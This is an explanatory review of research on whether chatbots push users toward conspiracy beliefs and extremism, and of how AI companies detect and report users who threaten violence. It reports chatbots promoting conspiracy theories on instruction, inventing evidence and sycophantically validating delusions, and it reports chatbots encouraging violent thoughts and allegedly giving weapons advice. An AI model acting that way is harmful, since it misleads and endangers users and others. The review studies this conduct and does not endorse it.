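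The same follow-up did find a small difference in general beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups secretly control world events. People who had argued with the chatbot a month earlier scored 3.3 points lower on a 100-point scale. These questions come close to measuring the conspiratorial mindset itself, so the result matters if it holds up. But the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.6 points, and there was some evidence that the type of conversation affected who returned for the follow-up.

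The Kirk conversations had no effect on support for political violence, but support was already so low that it had little room to fall. The experiment therefore can't show whether weakening a conspiracy belief makes someone less willing to endorse violence.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the opposite kind of influence. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot with instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. These are the average changes in belief, in points out of 100:

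| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

(The first three rows come from separate experiments with between 814 and 1,092 people each. The others come from a fourth experiment, in which the researchers explicitly allowed the chatbots to invent evidence.)

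The researchers' checks found about nine in ten of the theories false, but chatbots arguing against the theories were not consistently more persuasive than chatbots arguing for them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards also made little difference, because the standard version already complied with instructions to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations.

A fifth chatbot, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently. It made a real attempt to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Whether a chatbot can be used to spread conspiracy theories therefore depends a great deal on how its developer trained it. (Companies have released newer models since, and these may behave differently.)

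Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate information made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the remaining effect came from statements that were true but misleading, which checking each claim separately would not catch. For example, a chatbot can say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens without mentioning that there is no evidence of the alleged experiment being discussed.

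These experiments have three limits. First, everyone began unsure about the theory, so the results don't show what happens to people who already believe or reject it. Second, the researchers corrected the chatbot's false claims immediately afterwards, as research ethics required. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to slightly below where it had started. That is encouraging, but it leaves unknown how long the chatbot's effect would last without a correction. Third, the chatbots were instructed to persuade, while most chatbots in everyday use are not.

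In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

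So people can become considerably more convinced of a conspiracy theory without becoming much more willing to promote it in public. In the Reddit studies, researchers found little change in how people wrote after they joined a forum. If beliefs can shift without showing in public posts, this is only weak evidence that those people's beliefs stayed the same.

### Chatbots that agree too much

A chatbot can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory without being instructed to promote it. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them when agreement isn't warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or illegality. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single flattering exchange about a personal conflict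 made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political views, using three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun control and abortion, and participants rated their position and certainty before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots, which challenged people's views, had the opposite effect.

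Extremity here means how far a view lies from the middle, in either direction. Suppose one person's support for gun control rises from 70 to 75 out of 100 and another's falls from 30 to 25. Average support is still 50, but both people have moved 5 points away from the middle. Measuring only the change in average support would miss this effect.

A more extreme attitude in this sense is still far from extremism. Someone who moves from 70 to 75 on gun control holds an ordinary political opinion slightly more strongly. The conversations were also brief, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would grow over months of daily use or fade within a week.

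The findings about preference are at least as important for the question of whether chatbots attract people who already hold extreme beliefs. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

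Selection and influence can reinforce each other. A person who suspects a plot may leave a chatbot whose answers contradict the suspicion, settle on one whose answers don't, and then become more certain because of those answers. Comparing that chatbot's users with everyone else would not separate the two effects.

In theory, flattery can also mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) predicts that people who receive only confirming feedback on their guess about a hidden rule will grow more confident in it, and will be less likely to discover the right rule than people who receive contradicting feedback. Similarly, someone who thinks colleagues are plotting against them might ask a chatbot to list the signs of a workplace conspiracy. Every sign could be reasonable, and the person would probably recognise several in any office.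 Asking for innocent explanations would be more informative, but a suspicious person is less likely to ask for them.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically expose thousands of people to extremist arguments for a year to test whether a chatbot radicalises them. Several groups have instead used simulated users, which are scripts or AI models that play someone drawn to extremism.

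The most recent of these tests is Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation. The foundation supports an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe how their team built it:

1. They wrote opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send, based on research into real extremists' public activity.
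2. A panel of experts, including people who help others leave violent extremism, checked that the messages were realistic.
3. A simulated user carried on a conversation of several turns with each chatbot.
4. Judges scored the chatbot's replies against a set of written criteria.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the foundation about the test of 11 chatbots. In some conversations, the simulated user asks for information, to test whether the chatbot recognises when to refuse or give only part of an answer. Others begin with a grievance, to test whether the chatbot avoids pushing the user further into an ideology. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice says the judges often disagreed about what counted as a failure, which is unsurprising when the simulated user is angry but has not mentioned violence.

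*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by the extremism research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested general chatbots and companion apps. According to the newsletter *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a chatbot called Arya gave higher-risk answers in 162 of 180 cases (90%), compared with about 1 in 30 for mainstream chatbots. Companion chatbots were more likely than general ones to uncritically validate what the user said. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 during conversations. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down.

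Simulated users are well suited to comparing chatbots. If every chatbot starts with the same simulated user, a large difference in their answers must come mostly from the chatbots and not from the people they attract. This would be hard to establish in real use, because people who choose an unusual chatbot may well hold unusual views already. Their conversations would then look more extreme even if the chatbot behaved like any other.

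But a simulated user has no beliefs to change. It keeps talking because it was instructed to, while a real person might get bored, argue or close the app. A designer testing escalation will also script a user who escalates. In ISD's test, the simulated users moved closer to harmful action as the conversations went on, so the rising risk scores may partly reflect the script. After a calm, sceptical first reply, a real person might never have sent the more alarming later messages.

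These tests also can't measure how often such conversations happen. A chatbot that fails 3% of the tests could do more harm than one that fails 90%, if it has thousands of times as many vulnerable users. Simulations are therefore most useful for finding dangerous behaviour that a company should fix, while researchers have to study real users to find out what happens to them.

### What real conversations show

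*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this kind, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation on whether Claude's answers could distort the user's picture of reality. The most serious category, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or agree that there was a government plot, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief.

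Some of these users had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some later ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still believed the theory at the end of the conversation.

In most cases, however, users brought the idea to Claude. The most common problem by far was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, users asked whether a suspicion was right, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user. This pattern fits the idea that chatbots mainly amplify suspicions and beliefs people already have.

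Even so, the study can't show how much anyone changed. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they didn't know what a person had believed before it began. Most of the conversations with serious or moderate distortion escalated as they went on. This could mean that people became more convinced, or that they became more willing to say what they already believed. Someone who has believed for years that their neighbours are spying on them might begin with a question about a strange noise and mention the spying only once Claude seems sympathetic.

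The ratings are also uncertain. In more than 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's. But there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated every case "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

A more serious gap in the study, when it comes to extremism, is that the researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent. They wanted to know when Claude undermines people's own goals, and they did not think it should help with harmful ones. Someone who discussed plans to attack a mosque would probably not appear in the results.

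*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied far fewer people in much more depth, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. Where the model was known, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. About half of the people came to believe in pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. Conspiracy theories were less common, though three people felt that someone was watching them.

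| What a message contained | How often |
|---|---|
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of user messages |
| The chatbot claiming or implying that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot attributing great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Some form of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages |

These figures describe delusional conversations, but they can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The sample contains only people who came to harm, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so there is no comparison with similar users who stayed well.

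The order of messages suggests that the chatbot often followed the user's lead, at least in romance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. Conversations also tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but the messages may also be a sign that someone is already deeply involved.

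The most worrying result is that, in 82 messages the researchers found and checked in which users had violent thoughts about other people, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third and discouraged violence in only a sixth. Encouraging them was dangerous wherever they came from. (One passage in the paper gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, which may be a mix-up with the share in which it discouraged violence.)

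These 19 people may already have been delusional, or prone to delusions, when they started using chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) sets out two possible accounts. In one, the user introduces a false idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats. In the other, the user's delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. The study fits statistical models of both accounts to chat logs to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influence each other.

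This approach is better than counting messages because it uses the order of events. But it can't rule out an unseen cause. For example, a user who stops taking medication may become more delusional whatever the chatbot says.

### How a trial and a correlation can give different answers

Research on loneliness shows how easy it is to confuse selection with influence in studies of chatbots. In the four-week trial described earlier, people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. For that 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

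| | Trial result | Correlational result |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between people | The type of chatbot and conversation | How much they used the chatbot |
| Who decided | Chance | The participants |
| Result | No significant difference in loneliness | Heavier users were lonelier |
| Could selection explain it? | No | Yes |

Neither result shows whether chatbots make people lonely. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the random assignment could show whether one version was worse than another, but not whether using ChatGPT was worse than not using it.

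The correlation could arise even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suppose a study has 100 participants who are already lonely and 100 who are not, and that 60 of the lonely participants but only 20 of the others become heavy users. Of the 80 heavy users, 60 (75%) would be lonely, compared with 40 of the 120 light users (33%). Heavy users would therefore be more than twice as likely as light users to be lonely.

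Measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it removes this error, but not the effect of a life event during the study, such as a break-up. To find out what heavy use does, the researchers would have to partly randomize the amount of use, for example by asking a random half of the participants to cut back.

Researchers can also vary how the chatbot behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to support users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Over time, people who used the sycophantic version found human interaction less satisfying. Satisfaction is not the same as loneliness, but the result suggests that how a chatbot responds could affect people's social lives, even though switching between text and voice made no clear difference.

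The same reasoning applies to extremism. If a company found that its heaviest users held the most extreme views, that would be like the second column of the table, and it could simply reflect who uses the chatbot most and who stays. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs are like the first column, except that they did find effects. They are direct evidence that chatbots can influence beliefs, but most of the evidence on how much this happens in ordinary use is correlational.

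### Are people who are already inclined affected more?

Several findings suggest that people who already lean towards a belief are easier to push further, but none is conclusive. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority were more likely to adopt a distorted belief or act against their own values. Such people may be easier to influence, but the link could also arise because the same language model judged both the users' traits and the outcomes from the same conversation. For example, it might count the remark "you've opened my eyes" as evidence both that a user had adopted a distorted belief and that they treated Claude as an authority.

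The experiments avoid this problem because they measured people's characteristics before the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views and age had no reliable effect. The result for frequent users counts against the idea that heavy use in itself makes people easy to influence. However, people who use AI heavily to write software may have little in common with those who confide in it.

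Believers also remain open to counterarguments. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot reduced belief somewhat more among people who started with a stronger belief, with an extra drop of about 1.5 points for each additional 10 points of initial belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found no such pattern in the Trump experiment. If strong believers respond at least as much as others to a chatbot that disagrees with them, whether a chatbot argues for or against a belief matters as much as who is using it.

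The evidence fits the enhancement model from research on gangs better than selection or influence alone. People bring suspicions to a chatbot, ask questions that invite agreement and prefer chatbots that agree. The agreement then makes them more certain. Evidence from real conversations supports the first two steps, and experimental evidence supports the last two. No study has followed the whole sequence in the same people or shown whether it ends in extremist beliefs or just in stronger opinions.

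A direct test would measure people's conspiratorial mindset first, randomly assign them to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot for several weeks, and compare the effect on high and low scorers. If half of the participants count as high scorers, the estimated difference in effect between the two groups is twice as uncertain as the estimated overall effect. Measuring a difference as large as the overall effect with the same reliability therefore takes four times as many people. The Kirk experiment had 1,042 participants, so this test would need about 4,200, or nearly 17,000 if the difference were half as large.

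## How do AI companies identify users who may be heading toward violence?

AI companies mostly look for threats, attack planning and requests for dangerous information. Software searches users' conversations for these, employees review what it finds, and the company decides whether to ban the user or tell the police. OpenAI's main descriptions of this process don't mention conspiracy beliefs. In the best-known cases, users came to a company's attention because of what they wrote about violence. The hardest decisions are about users who write a lot about violence but don't say they plan to hurt anyone.

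### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a process with roughly five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and do. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained employee reads the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time, and may dismiss it.
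3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI bans them and tries to stop them from opening new accounts. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk in more depth using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If OpenAI sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it tells the police.

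A flag is only a reason to look more closely. OpenAI acknowledges that its software can detect worrying signals without fully capturing what the user intends, as might happen with someone writing a crime novel.

According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI's earlier policy was to consider police referral only for threats to other people, and to offer safety resources to users who showed signs of suicidal thinking.

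Anthropic seems to work in a similar way. According to its support documents, quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026), it normally gives authorities user data only in response to valid legal process. It makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death", if disclosure might prevent the harm.

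Both companies' thresholds depend on how soon the harm might happen, so they can exclude very serious harm that is not imminent. OpenAI suspended users who had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons, but it did not tell the police about them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation described in 이 (2026), *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*.

### Noticing change over time

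The closest thing to detecting drift is a feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. For example, a question about someone's daily routine looks harmless unless the user talked last week about killing that person.

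The summaries cover signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time. They don't record whether someone's opinions are becoming more extreme. OpenAI presents them as a way to make ChatGPT's answers safer and doesn't mention using them to decide whom to report.

In OpenAI's tests, this work improved safe responses in harm-to-others cases by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. If they are relative improvements, a 52% gain could mean going from 50% to 76% or from 20% to about 30%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. Those mistakes matter little if they only make an answer more cautious, but they would matter a lot if a summary were ever used as evidence against someone.

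OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause their accounts if this happens repeatedly. A pause is a much smaller penalty than a police visit, so OpenAI can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence.

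More sensitive software also flags more chats for people to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing material it has to read.

### How much the companies disclose

OpenAI said in the October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not break the referrals down by country or type of threat, give figures for earlier quarters, or say how many led to arrests.

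| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Emergency requests for user data from governments | July–December 2025 | 10 (OpenAI disclosed data in 1) |
| Emergency requests for user data from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The emergency requests, which come from OpenAI's report on government requests and its *Trust & transparency* page, are cases in which the authorities approached the company, so they say nothing about how often it approached them. The page has no figure for conversations flagged for violence or accounts banned for it. (OpenAI reports separately on content moderation in the EU, in its *Transparency Report 2025*.)

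OpenAI reports child sexual exploitation about 300 times as often as it refers people to the police over possible violence. This difference doesn't show which problem is more common among users, because software can often recognise a known abuse image by matching it to a database, while a person has to judge what the writer of a threat means.

The most useful missing figure is how many of the 200 people were dangerous. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it cites only two news stories, and the accused man in one of them denies guilt. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, including data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular measure. For others to judge the system, OpenAI would have to report its successes, how many referrals the police closed without finding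 a threat, and how many known attackers had used ChatGPT without anyone reporting them.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that its software detected the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that employees then considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether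 to tell the police. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Both the software and the reviewers identified the user. The company did not report her because its threshold required evidence of planning, but someone planning an attack may have no reason to tell a chatbot where and when it will happen.

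OpenAI has since told Solomon that it made its criteria "more flexible", according to Global News. Under the April policy, a user can now meet the threshold without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today, according to the letter, which The Logic quotes.

But OpenAI also said in late February that it had begun improving the criteria "several months ago". The more flexible criteria were therefore probably in place before the attack, but after the account's case had been closed. If so, one of the most useful things OpenAI could have done was to apply the new criteria to old cases. Solomon later said the company had agreed to do this, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm it to BetaKit.

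The ban did not stop the attacker from using ChatGPT, because she had a second account. According to CP24 (2026), OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name. A ban that works also prevents the company from seeing whether the person is getting worse.

Later reports suggest that some of the conversations were much more alarming than OpenAI's account implies. Mark Follman reported in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT described in chats how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers another report, which alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories and took part in violent fantasies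 in the months before the attack. If these conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI may have missed stronger signals than the ones it caught in June.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also accuses the company of not delivering the safety reforms it promised.

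An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. In June 2025, OpenAI could have given the police the user's descriptions of gun violence, but it had not seen a definite plan. The police could have visited her and perhaps checked whether she had access to guns, though it isn't clear what else they could have done.

### When users state a threat

A case in Florida was much easier to judge. According to the arrest report that Dellinger describes, a 30-year-old woman told Claude early on 26 September 2026 that she was about to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers decided to alert the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge of making written threats, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. (As of early October, Anthropic had not confirmed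 the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).)

These messages contained a target, a time and a weapon, details that the Tumbler Ridge reviewers reportedly did not find. But the woman told the police that she used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), so she may have been venting. The charge doesn't depend on whether she would have attacked anyone, so a conviction would show that Anthropic was right that she had made a threat, but not that it had prevented a shooting.

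OpenAI's referral of another Florida user is supported by more evidence. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He was soon threatening to rape and kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May. By then he was also threatening her family.

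The woman had kept screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages to her, so the police did not have to rely on the chats alone. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Still, some of what he typed was apparently untrue. He said he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

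Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. A court released the farmer after 54 days with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is innocent.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) relays a report that the woman's chatbot conversation was at least the third to reach the police since August. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in three months, so that count must cover only cases that became public. These are probably more dramatic than most, and people whom the police visited and quickly cleared are unlikely to appear in the news.

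### Terrorist plots and the Montreal arrest

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organisation in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) examines how chatbots contributed to such plots, focusing on practical preparation rather than propaganda.

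In late August 2026, police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack motivated by an extremist ideology. They allege that AI may have played a part in the planning. Most of the details are still secret, so it isn't clear what the teenager asked or whether an AI company noticed.

ICCT selected cases in which someone had plotted violence, so the cases can show what plotters use chatbots for, but not how reliable any warning sign is.

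| Case | What the user reportedly did | Kind of signal | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Described gun violence over several days | Preoccupation with violence | Banned the account, told the police only after the attack |
| Florida woman | Said she was about to attack a sheriff's office | Stated threat | Told the police |
| Florida man | Described how he would kill his former girlfriend | Stated plan, after a rapid drift from heartbreak to threats | Told the FBI |
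| Brazilian farmer | Discussed killing his son and attacking police | Alleged plan | Told the FBI |
| Montreal teenager | May have used AI to plan a school attack | Alleged plan with an ideological motive | Unknown |

There is no sign in any of these cases that a company acted on a user's style of thought. Over the course of the Florida man's messages, what he wanted to do to one person changed, but his beliefs about the world may not have. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that, among right-wing extremists, talk of violent action distinguished people who went on to commit offences better than ideology did.

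Companies mostly find what they look for, so these cases don't prove that a mindset detector would be useless. Someone who talked to a chatbot about secret plots for months but never mentioned violence to it before carrying out an attack would not appear among the referrals. But the missed opportunity at Tumbler Ridge is a poor argument for a mindset detector, because OpenAI's existing system had already found the attacker.

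### Legal duties to report

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers said they would regulate if OpenAI didn't change its practices. Solomon told BetaKit that a law requiring companies to report threats would fit his light-touch approach to AI (*OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police in hindsight*). In September, the federal government said the *Mother Jones* article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

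Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to cover consumer chatbots in a new version of its proposed online harms law. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. It also describes talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Using outside experts would leave less of the decision to a company that has its own reputation and legal liability to consider, but more people would read private chats.

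Elsewhere, some existing laws are relevant even though legislators did not write them with chatbots in mind:

- **EU.** Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen but not imminent, so it may require reports that OpenAI's own threshold would not. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but that doesn't settle whether Article 18 covers private conversations with a chatbot.
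- **UK.** Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to withhold information that one knows or believes might help to prevent an act of terrorism, unless one has a reasonable excuse. A planned attack with no political, religious, racial or ideological cause would fall outside it.
- **US.** Federal law requires online services to report child sexual exploitation they become aware of, but that duty does not extend to threats of violence. At state level, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. It doesn't create a similar procedure for users who threaten others.

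### Privacy and mistaken reports

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues against compulsory reporting and would prefer companies to be more open about how they make these decisions. A reporting law can easily lead companies to report too much. If a company risks a fine or a lawsuit for missing an attacker but faces no penalty for sending the police to a harmless person's home, it will be inclined to report anyone its reviewers are unsure about.

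Those mistakes would affect people who had treated a chatbot as private. Some of them might stop confiding in it, including people with violent thoughts whom it could otherwise have persuaded to seek help. Nobody seems to know how common this is, but the Florida woman described Claude as a diary, which suggests that some users don't expect anyone else to read what they type.

The police may also see only the user's half of the conversation. In both the Brazilian case and the Florida man's case, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show that the user was taking part in a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged the violence. Chatbots did encourage violence in some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A company might have a legal interest in leaving out its chatbot's replies.

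In response to such concerns, OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access to user data, work under confidentiality rules, and pass on only a small number of cases for deeper investigation. It also says it consults civil liberties experts and lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as account bans, though an appeal can't undo a police visit. Companies could partly address this by sending the whole relevant exchange with every referral and having outsiders audit a sample of cases, including ones where reviewers decided not to tell the police.

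Some proposals for better detection would make the privacy problem harder to solve. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that general safeguards against "violent extremist content" miss a lot because they focus on obvious names, slogans and explicit harms such as attack planning. Jihadists, right-wing extremists, incels and nihilistic groups use AI in different ways and have their own language and symbols. The researchers recommend that developers test their models separately for each of these groups and publish information about the tests.

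This is good advice for testing how a chatbot responds. Using the same subtle signs to flag users would be riskier, because many people who know incel slang are researchers, former members or worried parents. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs with each other and with outside experts, which could help them recognise a new extremist symbol quickly. But if companies also shared the names of suspected users, a person wrongly flagged by one company could come under suspicion on other platforms.

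### Sending people to trained helpers

Banning someone or calling the police is a poor way to deal with a person who is becoming more extreme but hasn't threatened anyone. ISD recommends that companies develop ways to intervene other than refusing requests and closing accounts, and that they build systems for prevention as well as for limiting harm.

OpenAI already does this for some other problems. ChatGPT shows local crisis services to people at risk of self-harm, and parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, it introduced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people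 to help.

Its April policy on violence does not describe a similar way to direct users to specialists who help people leave extremist movements. Some of these specialists checked the test messages for the Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark. A company could show a link to their services when a user expresses hatred of a group or admiration for an attacker, without identifying the user to anyone. A mistaken offer of help would do much less damage than a mistaken police report, though it might still offend the user or confirm their suspicion that the company is watching them.

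A company could fairly easily test whether people accept such an offer by randomly varying its wording and timing, then counting how many users contact the service. Testing whether the service makes anyone less extreme would be much harder, because the people who accept help may already be having doubts.

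## How well would a mindset detector work on chatbot users, and what could it be used for?

A mindset detector would be a very poor way to find dangerous chatbot users. Such people are rare, so a detector that classified 87% of users correctly would still be wrong about almost everyone it flagged. A detector trained on Reddit comments would probably be less accurate on chats. Detectors might be useful for studying large groups of users, where mistakes about individuals matter less. Companies can improve a chatbot's answers and offer people help without judging anyone's mindset.

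### How often would a flag be right?

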